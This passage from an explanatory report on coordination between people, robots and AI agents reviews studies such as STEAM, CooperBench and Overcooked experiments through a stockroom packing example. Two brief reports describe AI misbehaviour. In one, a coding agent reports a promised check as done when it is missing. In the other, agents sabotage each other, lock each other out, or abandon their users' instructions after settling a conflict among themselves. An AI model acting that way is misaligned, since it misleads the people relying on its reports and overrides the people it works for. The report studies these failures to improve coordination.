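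| A message leaves out something the writer should know. | The reader lacks information they need. | The reader already has it, or doesn't need it for this job. |
| The plan is older than recent messages about the work. | The plan is stale. | The messages didn't change this part of it. |
| Replies contain only "ok" or "done". | The reader has misunderstood. | The instruction was simple, and both can see the result. |
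| Nobody asks about a vague request. | The reader has filled the gap with a guess. | They have done the same job together many times. |
| Someone rewords or corrects a request. | The first reply missed the point. | They have changed their mind. |
| An agent repeats a step that failed. | It has ignored the feedback. | The fault was temporary, and trying again makes sense. |

Several signs can also have the same innocent cause. If the person was off sick on Wednesday, the plan will be a day older, the chat will be quiet and nobody will have asked about a vague note on order B. An agent that counted these as three separate warnings would overestimate the chance of a breakdown, just as the robot would be too confident about the person's order if it treated three mugs from one shelf as independent clues.

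## Returning to explicit coordination after a breakdown

After the person took the teapot, the robot estimated a 0.64 probability that both of them were packing B. That is high enough to justify speaking up, but a warning alone would not fix the problem, because they would still have to find out which assumption was false and agree on who packs what.

### Six steps of repair

A repair can follow six steps. Researchers have tested some of them separately, but apparently never the whole sequence.

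1. **Pause what is costly to undo.** The robot holds off sealing B's box. It can still fetch tape, which both orders need.
2. **Say what was observed.** The person took a teapot that only B contains, and A's box is empty.
3. **Name the conflicting assumptions.** The robot assumed that the person had A, and the person seems to be treating B as theirs.
4. **Propose a specific division of work.** The robot offers to pack A and leave B to the person.
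5. **Get confirmation.** The robot waits for an answer before it switches orders.
6. **Check the next action.** The robot looks at whether the person's next item is on B's list.

The robot could say, "I've stopped packing B. You took the teapot, which is only in B, and A's box is still empty. I'd assumed you were packing A, but we may both be packing B. Shall I pack A while you finish B?"

A worse message would be "There may be a conflict with the orders. Please check the plan and let me know. I'll carry on with B."

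The worse message is shorter, but it leaves the person to find the problem. They may look at the plan, see nothing odd and answer "It's fine", meaning that B is theirs. The robot could take this to mean that B is its own. It also keeps packing while the person investigates, so the duplicated work grows.

The better message is also useful if the robot's diagnosis is wrong. The person might be restocking, in which case nobody is packing A. Because the robot has said what it saw, the person can easily reply that they were only putting the teapot back, and the robot can make a new proposal. The wording "I'd assumed" also matters because the person never agreed to pack A, so "You were supposed to be on A" would be false and irritating.

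The better message takes about 16 seconds to say. If the person is standing nearby, the robot could instead ask "Are you packing B?" and, once they say yes, offer to take A. In a chat where each reply may take hours, the robot should put everything in one message.

The last step is easy to leave out because an answer seems to settle the matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one coding agent warned another that adding two particular pieces of code would cause a conflict. The other replied that it would add the complete section, including both pieces, and overwrote its partner's work. Because the reply repeated the details of the warning, a partner that checked only for a relevant answer could have mistaken it for agreement.

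### How a team commits to a plan

STEAM, the program whose rule weighs the burden of sending a message against the expected harm of silence, also has a procedure for reaching agreement. Tambe based it on Cohen and Levesque's theory of joint intentions, under which team members are jointly committed to a task when they all know that it is unfinished and all want it done. Each must also stay committed to it until everyone knows that it is finished, impossible or no longer needed. A member who learns this before the others may stop working on the task but must tell them.

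The leader establishes the commitment by broadcasting a request, which it repeats if the team has not committed within a time limit. The other members confirm in turn, and nobody starts until all have done so. Before Tambe added this procedure, one simulated pilot processed its orders early and flew towards the battle position while its teammates were still at base.

The robot has some obligations even before the last confirmation. If it offers to pack A and then learns the customer has cancelled A, it has to tell the person, even if they have not answered yet. It also has to repeat an offer that the person did not hear.

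Agents using STEAM skip the exchange when the expected harm of starting without it is less than the burden of sending the messages. If an agent wrongly skips the exchange and then receives its teammates' requests, it stops what it is doing and goes through the exchange. The stockroom robot has to do something similar after assuming, without asking, that the person had A.

The procedure does not settle disagreements. In the theory, a single refusal prevents a joint commitment, and Tambe leaves negotiation to future work. In STEAM itself, members follow the leader's choice even if they disagreed at first. In a stockroom, the person would normally lead but may not know that the courier is coming early. The robot should mention such a fact before it follows the person's choice.

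### Which failures stop the team

When a team member fails, STEAM uses three relations between roles, specified by the designer, to determine whether the team must replan.

| Relation | What the task needs | Stockroom example | Effect of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Every role | The courier will only take A and B together, so both need a packer. | The task stops. |
| OR | At least one of the roles | Either the person or the robot can print the labels. | The task continues if the other can do it. |
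| Dependency | One role needs another | The robot can seal B only after the person has wrapped the glasses. | The dependent role stops. |

Designers can combine these relations. If only the person may handle glass, order B needs

(person packs the mugs OR robot packs the mugs) AND person wraps the glasses

The person can still finish B if the robot's gripper fails, but B stops if the person has to leave, even if the robot still works. OR relations can also make a weak point easy to miss. A formation of helicopters can continue its mission after losing most of its members, but the mission stops if the lead helicopter crashes, because the others all depend on it. Tambe calls this a critical role failure.

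When a critical role fails, repair becomes a joint task in its own right, so the whole team commits to it and hears the result. In an early version of the simulation, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. With the role relations, the pilots can infer that nobody is scouting and look for a substitute:

1. Find the members who are able to do the job.
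2. Rule out anyone whose present role is already critical.
3. Announce the substitute to the team.
4. Have the substitute drop any old duties that conflict with the new role.

For the two packers, this procedure leads to the division that the robot proposed. The batch needs both orders, and nobody is packing A. The robot can pack A, and it isn't needed on B because the person is packing B too. But the person could reason the same way and also switch to A. If both switched without waiting for an answer, they would duplicate work on A and leave B half packed.

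The procedure can also be too strict. Suppose the robot's gripper fails at ten and both orders must leave at noon. The person's work on A is critical, so STEAM would rule them out as a substitute for B, even if they could finish A by eleven and then pack B. If nobody else is available, STEAM treats the whole task as a failure, which for the helicopters means flying home together. A stockroom robot should check whether one worker could do both jobs in turn before it abandons the batch.

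### A coach that interrupts the team

*Socratic* (Seo, Han et al., 2025) tested repair with people. Its AI coach watches a team, estimates what each member intends, and interrupts when those intentions are likely to lead to a poor result. The coach does none of the team's work. Several of the researchers had also worked on the detector for misunderstandings in heart surgery.

The study used two computer games in which a person and a robot could not talk and saw only part of the scene. In Movers, the pair had to carry three boxes to a truck, and lifting each box took both of them. The score was 150 minus the number of time steps they took. In Flood, the pair drove a police car and a fire truck and had 30 steps to rescue seven people at three sites. Either vehicle could handle two of the sites alone, but the pair had to repair a bridge together to reach the four people at the third, a shopping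 mall.

#### Learning what people intend

To train the coach, Seo and colleagues had 40 people play each game four times with the robot. While playing, the participants labeled the place they meant to go next by clicking on it, and afterwards they watched a replay and corrected any wrong labels. The researchers trained the model on all 160 recordings of each game but only 30% of the labels, because labels take a lot of effort to collect.

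For each member, the coach's model contains two sets of probabilities:

*P*(action | situation, intention)

*P*(new intention | new situation, last action, old intention)

The second set allows for people changing their minds, which many simpler methods of goal inference do not. During a game, the coach uses Bayesian inference to estimate each member's current intention from the actions so far.

When the researchers gave the learned model an intention and let it act, it completed the matching subtask within 20 steps in only 79% of trials for Movers and 58% for Flood. It did best when the intention was to go to the truck (99.6%), because a person carrying a box is almost always heading there, while someone with empty hands could be heading for any of the boxes.

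#### Deciding when to interrupt

The coach compares the score it expects from the members' present intentions with the score it expects from the best joint plan. It interrupts when

expected score with the best plan − expected score with present intentions > *c* + *δ*

Here *c* is the cost of interrupting, and *δ* is an extra margin that prevents interruptions for small gains. In Movers, *c* was 1 and *δ* was 5, so the coach interrupted only when it predicted a gain of more than 6. Suppose the person and the robot are heading for different boxes, and the coach predicts a score of 80, compared with 90 if both went to the same box. The gain would be 10, so the coach interrupts. If it predicted 85 for their present course, the gain would be only 5, and it would not interrupt. In Flood, where lives were at stake, *c* was 0 and *δ* was 0.1.

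When the coach interrupts, the game pauses and a speech balloon displays the message "a potential opportunity to enhance our teamwork", followed by a specific recommendation. A red circle marks the suggested destination. The person has to click "Confirm" to resume the game but can ignore the advice, so the click shows only that they have seen the message.

#### What the experiment found

For the main experiment, Seo and colleagues recruited new participants online and randomly assigned them to play with or without the coach. They analysed data from 30 people in each group. Each participant played one practice round and three test rounds of each game with the robot. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations in brackets. The Movers scores already include a one-point deduction for each interruption.

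| Game | Without the coach | With the coach | Average interruptions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Movers (score) | 78.6 (21.7) | 90.8 (8.4) | 3.9 |
| Flood (people rescued, out of 7) | 5.3 (1.7) | 6.1 (1.5) | 2.3 |

The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, but the differences in the table work out to about 0.74 standard deviations in Movers and 0.50 in Flood. Coached scores in Movers also varied much less, which suggests that the coach helped mainly by preventing very bad games.

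The Flood result may be less certain than it looks. Seo and colleagues report *p*-values below .001 for Movers and .01 for Flood, but the figures in the table would give about .006 and .06 if each person counted as one observation. The analysis may have counted each person's three rounds as separate observations, although they are not independent.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from repairing misunderstandings. The coach could see the whole scene, while the players saw only part of it, and it told them what to do next. Such hints could raise the score even when the teammates' intentions already matched. Comparing this coach with one that only said "You two are heading for different boxes" would help separate the two effects. A stockroom robot is in a weaker position than this coach, because it is part of the misunderstanding and may be the one that is wrong.

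Participants gave the coach an average rating of 3.81 out of 5 in Movers and 3.28 in Flood. In Flood, positive ratings outnumbered negative ones for every quality except timeliness, and one participant complained that a late suggestion had wasted a few moves. People with the coach scored better than people without it, but they did not rate the team's fluency significantly higher.

### Why coding agents break their agreements

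The players in those games could not talk to each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) found that software agents often fail to coordinate even when they can message each other at any time. It tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. In each task, the two agents worked on separate copies of the same program, and each had to add a different feature. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested both features.

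Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Being able to send messages reduced conflicts between the agents' edits but made no significant difference to their success, although they spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The agents could agree on who would change which lines and still write code that did not work together, for example because they had not discussed what values a setting should take. Similarly, the person and the robot could agree on who packs which box and still use different versions of the customer's order.

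Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find out why coordination had broken down:

- **Expectation (42%):** one agent clearly said what it was doing, but the other acted as if that work did not exist.
- **Commitment (32%):** an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent promised a check at particular lines and reported it as done, but the check was missing from the merged program.
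- **Communication (26%):** the agents did not exchange what they needed to. One asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

About three quarters of the failures fall into the first two categories, in which the necessary words had often been said. A robot that ended its repair when the person said yes would guard against the last kind of failure but miss most of the others. The percentages are rough because they rest on the researchers' judgement of 50 cases.

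#### What successful pairs did

The successful runs contained three patterns that were largely absent from the failed ones. When agents divided roles, both confirmed the division. When they divided the code, they named exact lines or files. When they disagreed about the approach, one offered mutually exclusive options that stated what each agent would do, and the other chose.

The robot could use the last pattern by saying, "Either you finish B and I pack A, or I finish B and you pack A." The person can then settle who does what in a few words. But if the person is restocking, neither option applies, so the robot must also accept "neither" as an answer.

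Early planning was linked to fewer conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, edits conflicted in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Runs without conflicts also had about two planning messages for every question, while runs with conflicts had about 1.3. Khatua and colleagues interpret the extra questions as a sign of trouble. These findings don't prove that plans or confirmations caused success, since agents that understood the task better may also have planned better.

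#### Do newer models coordinate better?

Coordination has improved since January, especially where designers add structure. CooperBench (2026), the benchmark's own report from May, tested GPT-5.5 on the full set of tasks. A single agent passed 56%, and two equal agents with a shared code repository passed 51%. A pair with a lead agent, a shared task list and shared notes passed 61%.

In follow-up trials on about 50 tasks, the number passed fell from 31 to 20 without the task list and to 15 without the notes. Among the equal pairs, 32% ended with identical sets of changes, because the agents had copied each other's work until only one feature was left. The packers would make the same mistake if they both switched to A. Most of the structured teams' remaining failures happened because the lead submitted a merged program that would not run.

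Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, built agreements into the software that runs the agents. For example, if repeated trouble leads the agents to adopt a rule that changes to shared code need a review, the software assigns a reviewer and checks for evidence of the review. Their pairs of agents passed 79.1% of the CooperBench tasks that remained after the researchers excluded 183 they judged to be broken. In a direct comparison on 47 tasks with the same model, pairs passed 28 and a single agent passed 26, too small a difference to show that pairs are better.

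A separate experiment by Du and colleagues provides better evidence for enforcing agreements. It tested new agents with and without rules that earlier agents had developed. The new agents' code behaved correctly in 25.4% of tests without the rules, 34.6% when the agents could read them, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them. In the stockroom example, enforcement would mean that a robot cannot seal a box until someone has confirmed who is packing it.

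*TeamBench* (2026) reports that dividing roles among agents often helped models that did poorly alone, but did little for stronger models or made them worse. According to *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), the most capable coding agents set new records in two cooperative games with unfamiliar partners, though their results in the card game Hanabi were mixed. On the original problem, Khatua and colleagues report in the October version of their paper that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under conditions in which agents solved three in ten.

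#### When the instructions conflict

In these tasks, the agents' goals were at least compatible. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a harder case. Three copies of the same model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. They quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

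With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. Agents that reached a truce recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions, explained this, and often asked for a human to step in. This supports naming the conflicting assumptions before proposing a solution, because an agent that blames its teammate's motives will propose the wrong solution.

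Agents may resolve a conflict among themselves without consulting the people they work for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the agents that lost abandoned their users' instructions. If two stockroom robots discover that different managers have promised the last teapot to different customers, they should stop and ask the managers, even if they could settle it between themselves.

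### Who does the work of repair

In the worse of the robot's two messages, the robot notices a problem and the person does everything else. Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, found this arrangement in interviews with 16 designers, developers and other practitioners who work on systems built with language models. They distinguish three ways of working:

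- **One-shot assistance:** the person makes a request and corrects the result afterwards. This is good enough for a summary or some routine code.
- **Weak collaboration:** the two go back and forth, but the person has to work out what went wrong, supply the missing assumptions and steer the system back.
- **Grounded collaboration:** the system helps to bring out assumptions, keep track of the task and show where understanding differs. The person may still have the final say.

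A long conversation can therefore look like teamwork while the person does nearly all the repair. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest judging a collaboration by who does the repair. The interviewees tried to reduce this work by narrowing the task, asking the system to restate its assumptions, and providing ways to revise or undo its output. The study describes these methods but does not measure whether they save time or prevent errors.

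By this standard, the robot's better message shares the work fairly well. The robot gathers the evidence, identifies its own assumption and proposes a solution, and the person has to judge whether it is right. But if agreeing is too easy, a busy packer might say yes to the proposal without thinking about it. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people whose assistant had asked about their preferences also accepted more of its faulty answers. By mentioning the teapot and the empty box, the robot gives the packer something to check against what they know.

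The person still has to do some of the repair. Only they can say what they promised a customer on the phone, and they may have reasons for wanting B that the robot doesn't know about. The robot can take over noticing, explaining and keeping records, and it should update the shared plan itself once they agree.

### False alarms and repeated questions

A false alarm during repair is more disruptive than a simple question, because it may stop the work. At a 0.30 chance of duplicated work, staying silent would lose 18 seconds on average, so a ten-second message is worth sending. The full repair message is not, because it takes 16 seconds and a reply would take a few more. A five-second question is still worthwhile, and the full message becomes worthwhile if the chance rises to 0.64.

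The pause should also stop as little of the work as possible. Seo and colleagues' coach stopped the whole game, which they counted as one lost time step. In a stockroom, the robot can usually delay sealing one box while the person keeps working. Seo and colleagues also warn that unnecessary interventions could harm performance and reduce trust. If their averages are per round, the coach interrupted about once every 13 or 14 steps. People may accept that rate for six short rounds but resent it over a full shift.

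Confirmation can also waste time. In the May CooperBench report, structured teams followed a protocol that had the lead repeatedly remind its partner to mark tasks as done. Without the protocol, the teams finished 17 seconds sooner at the median and passed 62% of tasks instead of 61%. The reminders apparently weren't valuable, though the shared task list was. By the same logic, the robot should ask about the division of work once per batch, and again only if something contradicts the answer.

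The robot should also learn from each answer. If the person says they were only moving the teapot out of the way, the robot should raise its estimate of how often people do that. Otherwise it will ask the same question the next time someone moves a teapot.

### Going back to silence

None of these studies tests how a team should return to implicit coordination after a repair. Seo and colleagues' coach kept watching to the end of each game, and the coding agents' tasks ended when they submitted their work. Zimmermann's medical students spoke less as they gained experience, but they were not recovering from a breakdown.

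A cautious approach would be to return to silent coordination one kind of job at a time. After the person confirms that they are handling B, the robot can pack A without asking, as long as their next few items fit that agreement. It should ask again at the start of the next batch, because the breakdown showed that its guesses about who does what were unreliable. It might stay silent about tape and liners, which had nothing to do with the problem.

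To decide when to stop asking, the robot could predict the person's answer before each question and track whether it was right. If a message takes 10 seconds and a wrong guess wastes 60, skipping the question saves time on average when the robot would guess wrong less than one time in six. A robot with an error rate of one in six would have less than a 5% chance of making 17 correct predictions in a row, since (5/6)¹⁷ is about 0.045. A run of 17 is therefore fairly good evidence that it can stop asking. If a wrong guess would waste 240 seconds, the error rate must be below one in 24, and the robot would need 71 correct predictions in a row.

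This calculation assumes that the batches are alike and that the person's answers are accurate. A new colleague, a changed rule about glass or an update to the robot's software would make the old predictions poor evidence, so the count should start again. The person should also know when the robot plans to stop asking. Otherwise they may take its silence to mean that nothing needs settling, as happened when the person and the robot both packed B.

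## Testing whether an agent coordinates well

Suppose a new robot arrives in the stockroom, and the number of orders packed each morning rises from 20 to 30. The increase alone doesn't show whether the robot coordinates well with the person, because the robot may simply be fast. Perhaps it packs whichever order is nearest, and the person does all the coordinating by watching it, working out what is left and keeping out of its way.

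### When cooperation is optional

Biswas, Palod and colleagues looked for this problem in four agents trained to play *Overcooked* with unfamiliar partners (*Who is Helping Whom?*, 2026). They distinguish tasks that require cooperation from tasks that one player could complete alone. In one kitchen, a counter separates the players, so neither can make soup without the other. In the second, either player can make soup alone. Passing onions across the counter is more efficient there, but it fails if the partner doesn't pick them up.

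To measure cooperation, they describe each action by the facts it needs and the facts it makes true. Two actions by different players are interdependent when

facts made true by the first action ⊆ facts needed by the second

Putting an onion on the counter makes "onion on counter" true, and picking it up from there requires that fact. Biswas and colleagues call such a pair of actions constructive if the object also ends up as part of the goal, such as a finished soup, and does not return to an earlier state. A handover is constructive if the person wraps a teapot and the robot packs it in B, but not if the robot puts the teapot back in front of the person unchanged.

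The agents first played with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter in the second kitchen. The highest-scoring agent, MEP, averaged 0.83 constructive handovers per game, compared with 6.59 if both players had followed the partner's strategy. It ignored 76% of the partner's offers. Two other agents ignored every offer and scored nothing.

They then recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot. The table gives the averages for games with human partners.

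| Agent | Score, cooperation optional | Constructive handovers | Offers ignored | Score, cooperation required | Constructive handovers | Offers ignored |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

Scores correlated strongly with constructive handovers in the kitchen that required cooperation (*r* = .81) but weakly in the kitchen that did not (*r* = .19). A good score in the second kitchen was therefore poor evidence that the agent had worked with its partner.

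In the first kitchen, each agent's score is about 5 times its number of handovers. This is what we would expect if each soup earns 20 points and needs three onions and a dish passed across the counter. The score and the handover count would then measure almost the same thing, so the strong correlation between them is unsurprising.

The measure also cannot detect a good division of labour, because Biswas and colleagues deliberately count only cases where one player's action enables another's. In the stockroom, if the person packs A and the robot packs B without handing anything over, they score zero even though they have coordinated perfectly. The measure can also count an onion as an offer when someone merely put it down.

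In early experiments, agents trained with a bonus for constructive handovers made more of them and did only slightly worse on the task. A designer who used such a bonus would have to watch for agents that pass things to the person just to earn it.

### Measuring fluency

Roboticists also measure fluency, which is how smoothly a team's actions fit together. Measures of timing can reveal differences in fluency that average efficiency does not. In *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, Hoffman and Breazeal (2007) had people build carts with a simulated robot that fetched the tools. One group's robot anticipated the next tool, while the other's only reacted. Average efficiency did not differ significantly, but the anticipating robot left shorter gaps between the person's actions and its own, the two spent more time moving at once, and people thought it contributed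 more to the team's fluency.

Hoffman later compared the common measures in *Evaluating Fluency* (2019). Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel (2019), in *MAD-TN*, define them for a packaging task much like the stockroom's. The least obvious is functional delay:

functional delay = start of the dependent action − end of the action it depends on

If the robot starts to seal the box 4 seconds after the person finishes wrapping the glasses, the delay is 4 seconds. If the robot starts moving 3 seconds before the person finishes, the delay is −3 seconds, which usually means the robot anticipated the person.

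| Measure | What a fluent team should show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Person's idle time | Little | The person may be busy correcting the robot's mistakes. |
| Robot's idle time | Little | The robot may have stopped to check the person's box. |
| Simultaneous activity | A lot | Both may be packing the same order. |
| Simultaneous idleness | Little | Both may have finished early and be waiting for the courier. |
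| Functional delay | Short or negative | The robot may have started early on the wrong job. |

When the person and the robot both pack B, neither is idle, they work at the same time, and neither waits for the other. They therefore score very well on these measures until they both reach for the last item.

Published results show some of these difficulties. In *A Modular Framework for Flexible Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), the robot was idle for 31% of an assembly task, but that figure included time spent on perception and on waiting for the person to finish. A robot that looks carefully before it acts would score badly on this measure. For all but one method of assigning work, *Grip-that-there* (2021) reports more simultaneous activity in a task that needed close coordination than in one that needed less. The researchers suspect this happened because the robot was slower than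 the person, which left fewer chances to work simultaneously in the task that needed less coordination.

Functional delay depends on which actions count as dependent. *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022) describes a box-packing study that measured the time from the end of the person's movement to the start of the robot's next reach. A robot would do well on this measure if it reached promptly, even if it reached for the wrong mug.

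It is also unclear how much people notice these differences. According to Isaacson and colleagues, Hoffman found that functional delay correlated most strongly with how fluent a simulated team looked to people watching videos. *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with videos of a real robot. The researchers made five sets of three videos, varied the timing within each set, and had about 50 people rate each set on eight statements. In 33 of the 40 comparisons, the evidence favoured no difference in ratings.

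The clearest effect came from a set of videos in which simultaneous activity rose from 28% to 49% and simultaneous idleness fell from 5.1% to 3.3%. Viewers agreed more strongly that the busier team worked fluently together. The other sets may have varied too little to show an effect. In the three videos about human idle time, for example, the person was idle for 73% to 86% of the task. The viewers also had no work of their own to finish, and someone waiting to do their part of a task might care more about a delay.

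Matsumoto and Riek add in *Fluent Coordination in Proximate Human Robot Teaming* that the usual measures work well in a shared workspace but less well when people and robots carry something together, or when the team has more than two members. These measures would be no use for the team that packs in shifts, because they would count the person's sleep as idle time.

### Testing common ground with people

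To benchmark common ground, Poelitz and colleagues designed text-chat puzzles in which one partner guides the other in building a pattern. After a practice round, each pair solves four puzzles that use the same pieces in different arrangements. A pair that builds common ground should therefore need fewer words and make fewer mistakes in later puzzles.

Half the participants gave the instructions and half placed the pieces. In each role, half worked with a shared view of the board and half without one. The researchers recorded whether the final pattern matched exactly, how many words the pair used, what they called the pieces, and how often they asked for clarification or corrected a misunderstanding.

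Pairs did better with a shared view (χ² = 11.57, *p* < .001), but they did not improve over the four puzzles in either condition. The conversations suggest why. In one, the person told GPT-4.1 to rotate a striped piece by 90 degrees, then had to give the same correction in the next puzzle. In another, the person placed a piece and asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece.

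Without a shared view, the pairs needed to check what they meant more often, yet they asked for clarification and corrected each other less. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people stopped trying because the model did not build on their questions. GPT-4.1 also used fewer words from puzzle to puzzle when it gave the instructions without seeing the board. Shorter messages accompanied growing skill in Zimmermann's medical teams, but here they seem to have come from a lack of checking. A falling word count is therefore a good sign only if the work stays correct.

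People adapted to the model. GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by identification numbers that its software needed, and some participants began writing instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". This made the messages precise, but people had to remember the numbers or ask for them again. A test that checked only whether the partners ended up with the same vocabulary would not show who had adapted.

Only one model has been tested on the benchmark, and the study included no pairs of people. Poelitz and colleagues instead compared their results with earlier experiments, some of which used speech, so some of the differences may come from typing.

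### The collaboration gap between agents

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 language models without any people. The task was to find a route through a maze of six by six squares, and each model attempted it in three ways:

1. **Alone with the full map.** This tests whether the model can solve mazes.
2. **Alone with two partial maps.** Each map hides about half the squares, but together they show everything. This tests whether the model can combine the information.
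3. **With a copy of itself.** Each copy has one of the partial maps, and both must agree on every move.

The second condition makes the test useful. If a model solves the maze when it has both partial maps but fails when a copy of it has one of them, the difficulty lies in working together rather than in solving the maze.

About half the models solved nearly every maze alone with the full map. Virtually all did reliably worse with a copy of themselves. Davidson and colleagues report both the share of mazes solved and a score that gives partial credit:

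score = (*a* − *b*) ÷ *a*

Here *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance remaining from the last valid position to the goal. If the shortest route is 8 steps and the pair stops 2 steps from the goal, the score is 0.75. The table shows results for six of the models, each paired with a copy of itself.

| Model | Mazes solved | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 0.99 |
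| Grok-3-mini | 82% | 0.90 |
| o3 | 66% | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 0.48 |
| Grok-3 | 13% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1% | 0.39 |

The choice of measure matters here too. GPT-4.1-mini covered a fair part of the route on average but almost never reached the goal.

Two agents can agree on words and still misunderstand each other. In one failure, two copies of Grok-3 described squares by coordinates, but one put the row first and the other put the column first. Agreeing on the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) did not expose the difference, because those coordinates refer to the same squares in both systems.

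Which model spoke first had a large effect. Together, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini solved 52% of the mazes when o3 spoke first and 31% when GPT-4.1-mini did. o3 typically began by setting out its map and a coordinate system, whereas GPT-4.1-mini explained its symbols but not how to name a square. When GPT-4.1-mini went first, o3 partly copied its looser style. Across 53 pairings, pairs that did more to establish a shared map and starting point scored higher (*r* = .69), although this may be because stronger models do both better.

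Testing an agent with a copy of itself can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 23% of the mazes with its copy but 82% when Grok-3-mini was its partner and spoke first. Some of its failures also came from the grading software, which could not follow the two copies when they explored separately. The same kind of problem caused GPT-5's few failures.

All 32 models are now more than a year old, and GPT-5 was already scoring near the maximum. Its score barely fell when the mazes grew to ten by ten, so this version of the test could not distinguish between the best current models. The method carries over to harder tasks, and CooperBench found a similar gap between single agents and pairs on programming tasks.

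### Which tests involve people

| Study | Who worked with the agent |
|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | Real people, a scripted partner, models of human players and copies of the agent |
| Hoffman and Breazeal | Real people, with a simulated robot |
| Weiss and colleagues | Real people rated videos of a person and a robot |
| Poelitz and colleagues | Real people |
| Davidson and colleagues | Only other agents |

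Tests with agents alone are much cheaper. Davidson and colleagues collected tens of thousands of conversations, far more than would be practical with volunteers. Agents also don't compensate for a poor partner as people do, which makes the partner's faults easier to see. But like the simulated human in the household tasks, agents can't show how real people would respond to a robot. A designer could use agents to find the obvious faults, then test with people to look for the rest.

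### Planting a misunderstanding

None of these tests creates a known misunderstanding and measures how well an agent handles it. A designer could do this by running matched pairs of episodes.

Both episodes in a pair use the same orders, shelves and robot plan, and the plan assigns A to the person. The person's instructions are to pack A in the clean episode and B in the planted one. The robot gets no hint about which episode it is in. Some clean episodes should include an innocent surprise, such as a teapot that the person has to move out of the way, because otherwise the robot has little chance to raise a false alarm.

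Each participant should probably see only one planted episode, since people who have found one trick will look for the next. The designer should also plant different kinds of misunderstanding, including an outdated plan and a missing message, because a robot could otherwise pass by learning to check who has order B.

| What to record | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Detections | The robot identifies the planted difference. A vague "Is everything all right?" does not count. |
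| False alarms | The robot reports a misunderstanding in a clean episode. |
| Delay | The time from the first visible evidence, such as the teapot, to the detection. |
| Messages | Everything that either party sends, including answers. |
| Recovery time | The time from the detection until both are packing the right orders. |
| Who made the repair | Who explained the problem, proposed the solution and undid the wasted work. |

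The rule for detections follows the same reasoning as strict scoring of predictions, which gives no credit for a near miss. The designer should judge whether the pair has recovered by the contents of the boxes, because both parties may believe they have agreed when they have not. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) likewise determines success from the state of the task and measures workload separately with questionnaires. It also warns that average times which include failed attempts do not show efficiency by themselves, since a pair that gives up early can look fast. Leaving the failures out can also mislead, because a robot that detects only the easiest misunderstandings will have a short average recovery time, so the designer has to count the misses as well.

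#### An invented example

Suppose two robots, X and Y, each go through 40 matched pairs. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Invented result | Robot X | Robot Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detections in 40 planted episodes | 36 (90%) | 28 (70%) |
| False alarms in 40 clean episodes | 16 (40%) | 2 (5%) |
| Average delay before a detection | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Average messages per episode | 5 | 2 |
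| Average recovery time | 90 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Repairs done mainly by the person | 27 of 36 | 7 of 28 |
| Time lost to each false alarm | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |

X detects more misunderstandings and detects them sooner. But its messages are vague, so the person usually has to work out what is wrong, and recovery takes three times as long. Suppose that a missed misunderstanding wastes 240 seconds, and that the times in the table include sending and answering messages. The average loss when there is a misunderstanding is

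detection rate × (delay + recovery time) + miss rate × 240

For X, this is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 240 = 114 seconds. For Y, it is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 240 = 107 seconds. When there is no misunderstanding, X loses 0.4 × 30 = 12 seconds on average to false alarms, and Y loses 0.05 × 20 = 1 second.

Half the episodes in the test contain a misunderstanding, but in ordinary work they would be much rarer. If one batch of orders in 20 has one, the average loss per batch is

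X: 0.05 × 114 + 0.95 × 12 = 17.1 seconds

Y: 0.05 × 107 + 0.95 × 1 = 6.3 seconds

Over 100 batches, X wastes about 28 minutes and Y about 10, so X is the worse teammate despite its higher detection rate. Most of the time X wastes is in batches where nothing was wrong. A real system could easily behave like X, since the 2021 detector for heart surgery raised an alarm in about 45% of the simulated operations that had no misunderstanding.

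The ranking depends on how much harm a miss does. With the other figures unchanged, X becomes the better choice once a missed misunderstanding wastes more than 22 minutes. A loss that large is unlikely if the robot is packing mugs but plausible if it is packing medicines.

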